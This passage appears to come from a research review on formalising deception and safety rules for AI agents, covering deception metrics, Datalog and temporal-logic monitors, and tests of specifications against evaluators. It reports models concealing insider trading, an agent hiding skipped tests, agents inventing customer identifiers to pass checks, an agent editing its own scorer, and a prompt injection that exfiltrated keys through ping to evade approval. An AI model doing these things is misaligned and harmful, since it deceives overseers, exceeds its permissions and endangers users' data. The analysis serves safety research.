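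$$\rho=\log\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{complete chain})}{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{broken chain})}$$

One score is positive when a model tends to invent the missing link and negative when it tends to overlook links that exist. The behaviour score δ is the probability that a model wrongly answers a question about a broken chain and then correctly answers a shorter question about the same gap. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the shorter question as what the model really believes. They also ask each question in reverse, to cancel out any preference for the word "yes".

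Both scores rose as the lists grew longer. Deceptive behaviour appeared when the lists reached 20 people for stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five people for Microsoft's small phi-4. Models that scored high on one measure also tended to score high on the other, regardless of the direction of their bias.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that systematic hallucination could explain a high ρ and that guessing could explain a high δ, but they regard high scores on both as strong evidence of deception. A model that aims only to answer correctly could also score high on both, which casts doubt on this view. Suppose the model can follow short chains but loses track of long ones, and then assumes nine times out of ten that the chain is complete. It would get 90% of complete long chains right and 10% of broken ones, so ρ would be ln 9, or about 2.2, and δ would be 0.9.

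### Deceptive outputs without a deceptive mechanism

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026), Shkolnikov also objects that ordinary limits on ability could produce Wu and colleagues' results, and that the model has no evident benefit from misleading the user. The paper starts with a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time it says it will trade and cover it up, but nothing in the machine selects the cover-up because it would mislead someone.

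Shkolnikov then tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose public weights made it possible to measure their preferences before they produced an answer. In one experiment, the models had to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". When later asked what they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. The conversation up to that question was identical every time, and so was the model's internal state, so there was no particular choice that a later answer could misreport. An evaluator who saw a model change its answer might therefore wrongly call it a liar. When the prompt did state a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of their answer probability.

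In another experiment, models answered questions about facts in a log they had just read. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so they sometimes give an answer to which they assign a lower probability. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one answer in five was false, and some of these false answers came from models that assigned the true answer a higher probability.

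The results were different when a model played a trader who had acted on a merger tip and had to tell a manager, Amy, whether it had received inside information. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't already know the answer, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is evidence of a deceptive mechanism, because the models' preferences depended on whether their answer could mislead her. The size of the effect varied with the wording, from 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen on positively framed questions to 8 and 1 on negatively framed ones.

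It is less clear whose aim the models were pursuing. In an exploratory comparison, telling the trader to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains. Giving the models the tactic of concealment raised their preference for it by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment establishes that a deceptive objective is the model's own.

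That is a stricter standard than ordinary deception requires, since an employee who lies to please his boss still lies. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside. The objective's source helps predict how a model will behave under other prompts, but it matters much less to Amy.

### Five disputed cases

The definitions give different verdicts on some familiar cases:

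- **Hallucination.** A chatbot invents a reference, and the user believes it.
- **Role-play.** At the user's request, a chatbot plays a pirate and boasts of the ships it has sunk.
- **Omission.** As in the earlier example, an agent gets a change approved by not mentioning that it skipped half the tests.
- **Flattery.** A chatbot tells a user that her faulty proof is correct. It does so from a habit it acquired in training, where people gave praise high ratings.
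- **Instruction.** An operator tells a support chatbot to say that no refund is available. The chatbot has information that one is, but it repeats the sentence, and the customer gives up.

The "ordinary judgment" column gives what most people would probably say, and a tick marks agreement with it.

| Case | Ordinary judgment | Causal games | Chen and colleagues | Belief misalignment | Shkolnikov |
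|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Not deception | No ✓ | No ✓ | Yes | No ✓ |
| Role-play | Not deception | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ |
| Omission | Deception | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ |
| Flattery | Divided | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instruction | Deception | No | Unclear | Yes ✓ | Unclear |

Wu and colleagues' scores are missing because they apply only to questions with a matched counterpart or a simpler follow-up. In words, they define deception as a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model considers false. This definition would probably classify cases much as Shkolnikov's does.

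Whether flattery counts as deceptive in a causal game depends on whether the chatbot gives praise out of habit or to get a good rating. If it stopped praising bad proofs once a good rating was guaranteed, it would count as deceptive in a causal game too.

The instructed chatbot is a false pass for the causal-game definition. It would have repeated the sentence even if the customer had been certain to give up, so it didn't intend the customer's decision. But the operator did intend it, so a specification could avoid this false pass by treating the operator and the chatbot as one agent. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the verdict depends on whether the customer's giving up serves any of the chatbot's objectives.

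Evaluators' written instructions mostly match ordinary judgment about mistakes. Under the rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), ordinary errors, open persuasion and accidental mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer are not deception. People can apply such criteria fairly consistently. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers judged whether a model had recognised that a programming task was infeasible or had conflicting constraints, and had still given a misleading final answer. They agreed on 92% of 50 responses, but both worked from the same criteria, which already included recognition.

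### Whether language models believe or intend anything

A definition that mentions belief or intention is of little use if language models have neither. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in these systems. A model's words could refer to things in the world without the model meaning anything by them.

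Other researchers use a less demanding standard for belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined whether a model's outputs fit a single underlying set of beliefs. Early models often didn't behave coherently enough to fit one, but highly capable models do, and ascribing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept all of its results and still deny that the models believe anything.

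A formaliser doesn't have to answer the sceptic, because a specification needs only the predictions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises the more practical worry that a model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A belief that predicts a model's behaviour under one prompt may not predict it under another, so a specification should state the range of prompts over which the belief has to hold.

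Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the model. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that an internal state that carries information counts as a belief only if the model uses it to produce behaviour that fits. They think a state can meet such requirements to varying degrees. If so, a formal specification would need a threshold for what counts as a belief.

A definition based only on effects avoids these disputes. People who disagree about machine minds can still agree on whether a customer ended up with a false belief, and a developer can't excuse a misleading chatbot by saying nobody has proved it meant to mislead. The drawback is that such a definition doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie, and the two need different remedies. Better data may fix a mistake, but a model that misleads people when it gains from doing so may behave perfectly in tests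 where it has nothing to gain. Williams and colleagues add that the hope of detecting deception from a model's internal states depends on a richer definition, in which those states matter.

The causal-game definition also refers only to behaviour, but it distinguishes lies from mistakes by including what the agent would have done in other circumstances. This makes it harder to check. An evaluator with a single transcript can see what the agent said and perhaps what the user came to believe. To find out why the agent said it, the evaluator needs further runs in which the outcome is guaranteed or the facts are changed.

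## Writing rules for agents that use tools

It is usually easier to establish what an agent did than why it said something. An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that, for example, look up an order or send an email. Every call has a name and arguments of fixed types, such as an order number or a sum of money, and software can log the calls in order. Rules can refer directly to the names, arguments and order of calls, without anyone first defining what a sentence means. A monitoring program can also check each call against the rules before the call takes effect.

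A single tool call often doesn't contain enough information to judge whether it is safe. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) gives the example of an email tool. Sending an email is harmless if its contents come from a public document, but may not be if the agent has just read a secret file and a document in which an attacker hid instructions. Rules for agents therefore have to refer to earlier events too.

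### Temporal rules and Datalog rules

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "previously" to ordinary logic. Suppose an airline's agent must check that nobody has flown on a reservation *r* before cancelling it. The rule is

$$\text{always}\,\big(\text{cancel}(r)\rightarrow\text{previously}\;\text{check}(r)\big)$$

This is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. A monitor can detect a violation as soon as the agent tries to cancel, and prevent it by blocking that call. "The customer eventually gets a refund" is a liveness property, which a monitor can't guarantee by blocking calls.

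*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule language of this kind for a system called Agent-C. One of its examples is a shop whose agent must identify a customer, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. The example rule lets the agent fetch an order only if an earlier email lookup found a customer and that customer owns the order. The rule mentions only email lookups, so by itself it would also stop the agent from fetching an order for a customer who gave her name and postcode.

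Datalog, which computer scientists developed for querying databases, uses rules with a conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. Palumbo and colleagues' rules for the email tool include these:

```
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
```

The top rule blocks an action that sends a secret to an outsider if untrusted input influenced the action. Under the other two rules, untrusted input is "tainted", and so is anything that depends on something tainted. The last rule is recursive, so it can follow a chain of influence of any length. Datalog conditions may also contain "not". As long as no predicate depends on its own negation, every question about a finite list of facts has a definite answer, as a formal specification requires.

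### A policy on personal data

Suppose a shop tells its customer-service agent, "Do not share a customer's personal data without consent." Whoever turns this instruction into rules must decide several things it leaves open.

The word "share" has to be defined as a list of actions. The agent can email people and book couriers, which are both tool calls with a named recipient, but it can also reveal data in the chat, which isn't a tool call. When Palumbo and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions, the attacks that still took effect worked through the agent's final text reply, which the monitor didn't check. The shop could let the monitor check chat replies by making the agent send them through a tool. Sending a customer her own address isn't sharing, so the rule also has to check whether the recipient is the customer.

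"Personal data" could mean certain fields in the customer database, such as name, address and order history. It is harder to decide whether a particular message contains any of them. One way is to follow dependencies, as in the rules for "tainted". But Palumbo and colleagues' system records a model's output as depending on every message the model was given. Once the agent has read Ms Ortiz's address, even an email asking the warehouse whether a lamp is in stock would count as containing the address. Searching messages for the exact address avoids this false alarm but misses descriptions such as "the yellow house opposite the station".

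A language model can read the message instead. In Palumbo and colleagues' test with the personal assistant OpenClaw, a manager's agent asked when a man named Alex was free. The first draft of the answer mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. A language-model check rejected it, and the second draft gave only the times. Palumbo and colleagues warn that any detail such a check misses is a privacy breach and that nobody has established the check's error rate under attack.

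Consent is easiest to handle when the customer ticks a box on a form that names the recipient and the kind of data. If she writes "sure, go ahead" in the chat, a classifier or a person has to decide what she agreed to. In Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules, a confirmation anywhere earlier in the conversation is enough, so a "yes" about one reservation can count for another. In their retail rules, an earlier confirmation counts only if it matches the proposed action and concerns the same order. Consent to sharing data should probably be at least that specific.

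The policy also doesn't mention how long consent lasts. It could cover one message, one conversation or all future dealings. In a drug-safety system that Palumbo and colleagues tested, an approval counts only within the agent session that obtained it. Let us choose 30 days, or until the customer withdraws. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so the system has to supply the age of each consent as a fact. The rules are then:

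```
Deny(a) :- Send(a, r), Carries(a, c, k), r != c,
           not Consent(a, c, r, k).

Consent(a, c, r, k) :- Grant(g, c, r, k), Before(g, a),
           AgeInDays(g, a, n), n <= 30, not Withdrawn(g, a).

Withdrawn(g, a) :- Grant(g, c, r, k), Withdrawal(w, c, r, k),
           Before(g, w), Before(w, a).
```

In words, the monitor blocks any action *a* that sends data of kind *k* about customer *c* to another recipient *r*, unless *c* agreed within the last 30 days to share data of kind *k* with *r* and hasn't withdrawn consent since. The letters *g* and *w* stand for the events of granting and withdrawing consent.

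| Words in the policy | Predicate | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| share | Send | The tool call's name and recipient |
| a customer's personal data | Carries | A list of database fields, and a classifier for free text |
| consent | Grant | A form, or a classifier or person for chat messages |
| (no words) | AgeInDays | Somebody's choice of 30 days |

People usually take consent to imply that the customer understood what she was agreeing to and could have refused. The predicates cover neither condition, so consent obtained through a misleading form produces a false pass. They also omit the recipient's purpose, so a courier could use the address for advertising without breaking the rule.

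The rules also produce an obvious false alarm. Ms Ortiz orders a lamp for home delivery, and the monitor stops the agent from giving her address to the courier because she never ticked a box. The shop could fix this by treating an order for delivery as consent to share her address with the courier. The shop would then be deciding that consent can be implied, which the original sentence left open.

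### From a written policy to enforced rules

Real policies contain dozens of such sentences. In autoformalisation, an AI model translates them into a formal language. Palumbo and colleagues propose two checks on the result. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule, and faithfulness means that every rule has a justification in the text. A faithfulness check should flag the 30-day limit above. A requirement can pass the coverage check even if its rule omits one of its conditions.

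*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole process. One language model writes rules in Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon. A program checks the rules for errors such as contradictions, and other language models compare them with the original text. Mondl and colleagues tested the system on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Another group had written an 88-rule policy for the benchmark and coded 23 of its rules by hand. That group counted no violations with those 23 rules in force, but the rules from Mondl and colleagues' system blocked 167 of the 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks.

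Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover more of the policy, which is probably true. But they also report that, across the three versions of the agent, the Cedar rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record on ordinary tasks, and all 99 such runs on tasks designed to provoke violations. A rule that forbade all writing would have blocked only six more. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. A live agent could have done both and tried again, but the test replayed old runs. It measured coverage, so it doesn't show whether the rules would let a well-behaved agent do its job.

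Cedar also does not track earlier calls, so it suits rules about permissions better than rules about the order of calls. Three other systems do track past events, and their developers tested them with live agents.

Agent-C checks each tool call while the model is generating it. It uses a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together, to determine whether the call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to produce another call. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy. Conformance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

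Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records which events influenced which and applies the Datalog rules before each action. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent why. With FORGE, the average task success of three leading models on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 airline trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of them.

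Protection against attackers had a larger downside. On AgentDojo, FORGE cut successful attacks to 0.9%, from 14.1% for an agent with only a prompt-based defence, but ordinary task success fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's whole plan before the agent calls any tool. In one example, an agent plans to look up a reservation, check that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. Dafny, a program that proves things about other programs, finds that the plan never checks whether anyone has already flown, so the agent has to revise it. A monitor then checks each call, since the agent may depart from its plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way forward. On 207 tasks with four models, the system achieved 100% conformance, compared with at most 93% for other methods,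 and on average 1.7 times the task success of the best of them.

### What "100% conformance" is conformance to

Kamath and colleagues describe Agent-C's result as "perfect safety", but they measured whether the agents' tool calls satisfied the formal rules. A bug-free monitor that blocks every call that breaks a rule will produce 100% compliance, however bad the rules are. The figure is therefore good evidence that the monitor works, but almost no evidence that the rules are good.

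The shop requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, although she had paid by credit card. Agent-C's rule prevents this by requiring that the payment method match the original or that its identifier contain "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but it omits the word "existing". A refund to a stranger's gift card would be allowed unless the refund tool or another rule checks the card.

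A formal specification can also omit a whole requirement. Both τ²-Bench policies allow only one tool call at a time, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their Datalog rules don't enforce this. With FORGE running, agents made several calls at once in 34.0% of airline turns with tool calls and 20.4% of retail ones.

He and colleagues checked each policy clause by clause to make sure they had formalized every rule about changes, such as edits to a database entry, that a monitor could enforce from the record of tool calls. Reading out Ms Ortiz's address in a chat doesn't change a database, so the formal rules could omit the personal-data policy and conformance would still be 100%.

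### Two figures from a survey

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. They call specification the bottleneck, because on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language were correct. They also report a study in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were both safe and correct. They rate the certainty of both findings "Very Low".

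The 24.8% comes from *Planetarium*, in which Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to translate descriptions of simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks, into a language that planning programs can read. They gave it no examples. Of its translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. According to Dantas and colleagues, the 34.2% is the score of the best model with extra training for the task.

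These figures are about planning problems, not safety rules, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models' translations often passed every automatic check, including review by another language model, but matched the reference version less reliably. Someone who translates a safety policy should therefore not take the fact that a rule runs without errors as evidence that it is the right rule.

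The 94% comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two small open-weight models on τ-bench, with and without a verifier that could reject proposed actions. The verifier was not a formal monitor but the same language model with a different prompt. The 94% is the share of rule-breaking proposals it intercepted for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the retail tasks. Their results for tasks completed without any violation were as follows:

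| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues explain the low figures by saying that agents found other unsafe routes when the verifier blocked them. The table doesn't support this, because the figures were at least as low without a verifier. In one of Sah and colleagues' examples, an agent with no verifier was serving a customer who was reluctant to identify himself. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the shop's system accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

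GPT-OSS-20B used invented details like these in 93.7% of its retail runs. The 94% interception rate can hardly include most of them, because the verifier rejected proposals only slightly more than once per run on average across the study. Sah and colleagues say that verifiers of this kind have trouble telling whether an identifier is genuine.

Sah and colleagues' result is weak evidence that blocking fails in general, because the stronger models that Kamath and Palumbo tested completed more customer-service tasks with formal rules than without them. The result does reveal a weakness in rules like Agent-C's, which requires a successful email lookup but doesn't require that the customer supplied the email address. An agent that guessed a real customer's email address could open her orders without breaking the rule.

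Sah and colleagues suggest requiring every identifier to appear in an earlier tool result. This rule is easy to write in Datalog, but it would also have to accept identifiers that customers type. Work by He and colleagues already uses a similar rule, which requires the amount of a refund to come from a reservation the agent has looked up.

### Which concepts fit rules over actions

Authorisation is the concept best suited to rules, because it depends mainly on who permitted what, which a system can record. A rule could have stopped the agent that deleted another team's file from the shared build cache, provided the system recorded who owned each file. Rules can also cover the parts of power-seeking that involve tool calls, such as acquiring permissions. They work for privacy when data is labelled and recipients are named, but less well when someone has to interpret a message.

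Harm and deception are hard to express as rules about tool calls, because a log of those calls doesn't record what would have happened otherwise or what a reader came to believe. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for enforcing rules outside the model and explicitly excludes deception within models from its scope.

Rules can still make some deception pointless. Palumbo and colleagues' rules for a coding assistant prevent it from publishing code until security scanners have passed every recent edit. The monitor reads the scanners' output directly, so the assistant gains nothing by claiming that a scan succeeded. A similar rule would deal with the agent that got a change approved by not mentioning that it had skipped half the tests. If the system accepts no change until all the tests have passed, nobody needs to decide whether the agent's report was deceptive.

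FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor sees every relevant action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts about events. Even when a monitor sees an action, the person who wrote its rules may not have understood what the action does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, which needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown machines, but not for `ping`, which checks whether a machine is reachable. Instructions hidden in a file told the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address to ping. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server without any command that needed approval.

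## Testing the specification against evaluators' judgments

A monitor can enforce a rule perfectly even if the rule misses what evaluators care about, and no proof can rule this out. To prove that two descriptions agree, both must be in a formal language, and the evaluators' concept isn't. Someone could write a second formula for the concept and prove it equivalent to the first, but the second formula might be wrong. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) states that there is no algorithmic way to ensure that a specification matches what its user intended.

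People can test the specification by comparing how it classifies cases with how evaluators judge them. Every mismatch is either a false pass, where the specification accepts a case that evaluators judge unsafe, or a false alarm, where it rejects a case they judge safe.

### Two error rates

If *S* is the specification and *E* the evaluators, the two rates are

$$\text{false-pass rate}=\Pr(S\text{ accepts}\mid E\text{ rejects}),\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\Pr(S\text{ rejects}\mid E\text{ accepts})$$

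Neither means much alone. A specification that accepts everything has no false alarms, and one that rejects everything has no false passes.

Computer scientists usually discuss these errors in terms of "soundness" and "completeness", but they don't agree on which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects correct behaviour (no false alarms) and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour (no false passes). *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) use the words the other way round. If a developer calls a safety rule "sound", it is worth asking whether they mean that nothing bad gets through or that nothing good gets blocked.

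### Test cases and altered outputs

The simplest test for both errors needs only some inputs with known correct outputs, so the tester can run it before the program is written. If the specification rejects a correct output, that is a false alarm. The tester then changes the output to a wrong one, and if the specification accepts it, that is a false pass.

Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to occur in both lists, and no element to occur in the result twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] it accepts the right answer, [2,3], but it also accepts [2] and the empty list, because it doesn't require the result to contain *every* common element. A program that always returned an empty list would be provably correct under this specification.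 Replacing "only if" with "if and only if" fixes the problem. In the same evaluation, automated tests found three mislabelled specifications and two with copy-paste errors that the human reviewers had missed.

How well the method works depends on the choice of cases. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, give the requirement "Only students can be enrolled in courses". GPT-5 wrote two test cases for it: an enrolled student, whom the rule should allow, and an enrolled professor who isn't a student, whom it should reject. The most common mistake among Cunha and Macedo's own students was to write that no professor is enrolled in any course, which gets both cases right. But a person in this model can be both a professor and a student, or neither, so the faulty rule wrongly rejects an enrolled professor who is also a student and wrongly accepts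 an enrolled person who is neither.

Some specifications can't be run on a test case, so checking that they accept it requires a proof. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had experts write specifications for the 164 short programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval. The best AI prover they tried could show that the specification accepted every correct test case for only 50 of the problems. The other failures may be due to mistakes in the specifications or to a prover that was too weak, and a failed proof doesn't show which. A proof that a specification accepts a wrong output shows that the specification is faulty, but failing to find such a proof is much weaker evidence that the specification is strict enough.

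### Asking about the cases where drafts differ

Evaluators' time is limited, so it makes sense to ask them about cases where their answer would change something. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) presents TiCoder, a system that does this for programmers. An AI model writes several candidate programs for a request, and TiCoder looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, then asks the user which output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates.

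Lahiri reports a study with 15 professional developers, in which the share who correctly evaluated AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small, and it measured judgments about programs rather than how faithful a specification is. But TiCoder's way of choosing questions should also work for safety concepts. If one draft definition of cheating covers reading an answer off a file name and another doesn't, evaluators should see that case before another example of an agent editing its own scorer, which both drafts count as cheating.

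### Tests written to break things

Competitors on the programming site Codeforces can submit "hacks", which are inputs designed to break one another's programs. Agarwal and colleagues used hacks to test formal specifications that AI agents had written for 581 contest problems. The site's official tests consist of valid inputs and correct outputs, so they mostly reveal false alarms. The hacks supplied most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which reveal false passes.

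| Model | Specifications with no false alarm in the tests | With no false alarm or false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Newer models would probably score higher, but the gap between the columns matters more. Someone who had tested GPT-5.3 Codex only on correct examples would have wrongly approved about a quarter of the specifications that passed. For example, one problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor, but the model's specification only ruled out pairs in which both numbers were even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

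These errors don't usually come from misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex write ordinary Python programs for 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, and it solved 153 of them.

They also asked the same model to judge its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that had failed a test, a false-pass rate of 26%, and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test, a false-alarm rate of 8%. A different model might have caught more of the errors. The result is still a reason for caution about having an AI judge approve safety specifications, because each of the 49 failed on a concrete case that a program could check.

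An AI model that drafts a specification may also copy the faults of the system it is meant to constrain. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a C program, without mentioning that the program might be wrong. In 903 cases the program was wrong, so a faithful specification should have made verification fail. Wang and colleagues classified the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of these faulty programs. When a faulty program passed, the specification had more often adopted the program's mistake than been too weak to expose it. With GPT-5.5, the specification had adopted the mistake in 27 of 33 cases. A formaliser who asks a model to draft a rule should therefore be careful about showing it logs of what agents usually do, at least if the logs don't include the evaluators'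 verdicts.

### Agreement between independent versions

If no evaluator is available, one can ask a model for many specifications and keep the most common, but this can fail because models repeat their mistakes. One HumanEval problem asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Dai and colleagues collected 30 specifications from one model. Five were correct, but eight made the same error of allowing −1 for any list, and a vote would have chosen that version.

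Their remedy is to make the model formalise each task in two different languages. They build both languages from fragments of the model's first attempts, but cut the fragments differently so that the model can't translate a formula piece by piece from one to the other. They accept a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder problems, about 47% of accepted specifications passed every test, averaged over tasks and three model settings, compared with 20% for voting.

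This method accepted a specification for only 9% of those tasks, while voting accepted one for 49%. But the first attempts included a correct specification for only 13% of the tasks, so most of what voting accepted must have been wrong. Using two languages reduced shared errors but didn't eliminate them. When both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 5.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% within a single language.

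Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. Another HumanEval problem asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but doesn't specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. In one of Dai and colleagues' languages, eight of ten specifications made the answer "no" for an empty word. In the other, all ten made it "yes". Either language alone would have suggested a near-consensus. Only the user can decide which answer is right, and without the comparison they might not have known there was a decision to make.

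Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried something similar with the entry criteria of clinical trials, such as limits on age or blood pressure. One AI agent wrote a formal condition, another wrote a program, and Dafny checked whether the program satisfied the condition. The check succeeded for 59.3% of documents when both agents used the same model, and for 34.4% with the strongest pair of models. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, since Maji told one agent to keep to the literal wording and the other to infer the clinical intent.

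Maji's experiment also produced uninformative agreement. In an earlier version, both agents received the same list of extracted facts, and 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt. In a later run, one program passed by calling the other agent's condition instead of computing its own answer. Likewise, if two teams formalise a safety concept from the same summary of the evaluators' views, their agreement would reflect the shared summary rather than independent readings of those views.

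Comparing an AI's specification with a human expert's is again limited by what the prover can prove. Yang and colleagues had 29 problems for which both the AI and the expert had produced a specification that passed their tests. Provers established that the two specifications were equivalent for 9 problems. For 3 more, they proved only that one specification implied the other, and the researchers confirmed by hand that the two were equivalent. For the other 17, they proved neither direction, but the specifications may still be equivalent. When specifications do differ, the expert may be wrong, as the reviewers of the "common elements" specification were.

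### An invented test of the personal-data rule

All of these experiments concern programs with a right answer. For a safety rule, the evaluators' verdicts have to take its place. Suppose that the shop with the customer-service agent wants to test its formal rule about sharing personal data. It draws 1,000 transcripts at random from the agent's ordinary work, with the rule switched off. A panel of evaluators, who can't see the rule's verdicts, rejects 100 of them. The rule flags 120, of which 80 are among the panel's 100. (These numbers are invented.) The rest follows by subtraction:

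| | Panel rejects | Panel accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Rule passes | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The specification passed 20 of the 100 transcripts that the panel rejected, a false-pass rate of 20%, and flagged 40 of the 900 that the panel accepted, a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The false-pass rate is uncertain because the panel rejected only 100 transcripts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%.

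The shop could also report that the rule agrees with the panel on 94% of transcripts. That sounds impressive until one notices that a rule that never flagged anything would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Given how often each rejects a transcript, the panel and the rule would agree on 80.4% by chance, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.94-0.804}{1-0.804}\approx0.69$$

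where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Reading the mismatches is more useful than any of these figures. Suppose 30 of the 40 false alarms are home addresses that the agent gave to couriers. Once the shop counts an order for delivery as consent, the false-alarm rate falls to 10 in 900, or 1.1%. If most of the false passes describe a customer's house without quoting her address, they will be harder to fix. After any change, the shop needs to test the rule on new transcripts, because with enough exceptions it could make any rule fit the old ones.

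### Disagreement among the evaluators

The false-pass rate is calculated as if the panel's verdicts were correct, but another panel might have judged differently. Suppose a second, equally qualified panel also rejects 100 of the 1,000 transcripts, and 85 of them are the same. The second panel then accepts 15 of the 100 transcripts that the first rejected. Its false-pass rate measured against the first panel is 15%, and the rule's 20% is not much higher.

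The panels' disagreement also limits how well any rule could match both of them. A rule has to contradict one panel or the other on each of those 30 transcripts, so its average agreement with the two panels can't exceed 98.5%. A rule that matched the first panel perfectly would have reproduced that panel's peculiarities along with the concept.

Keeping the individual votes helps show how serious the false passes are. If the panel rejected those 20 transcripts by three votes to two, the rule fails mainly where the evaluators themselves are unsure. If the panel rejected all 20 unanimously, the rule has a serious gap. The false-pass rate is 20% in both cases, so a developer should report the rate for unanimous rejections separately.

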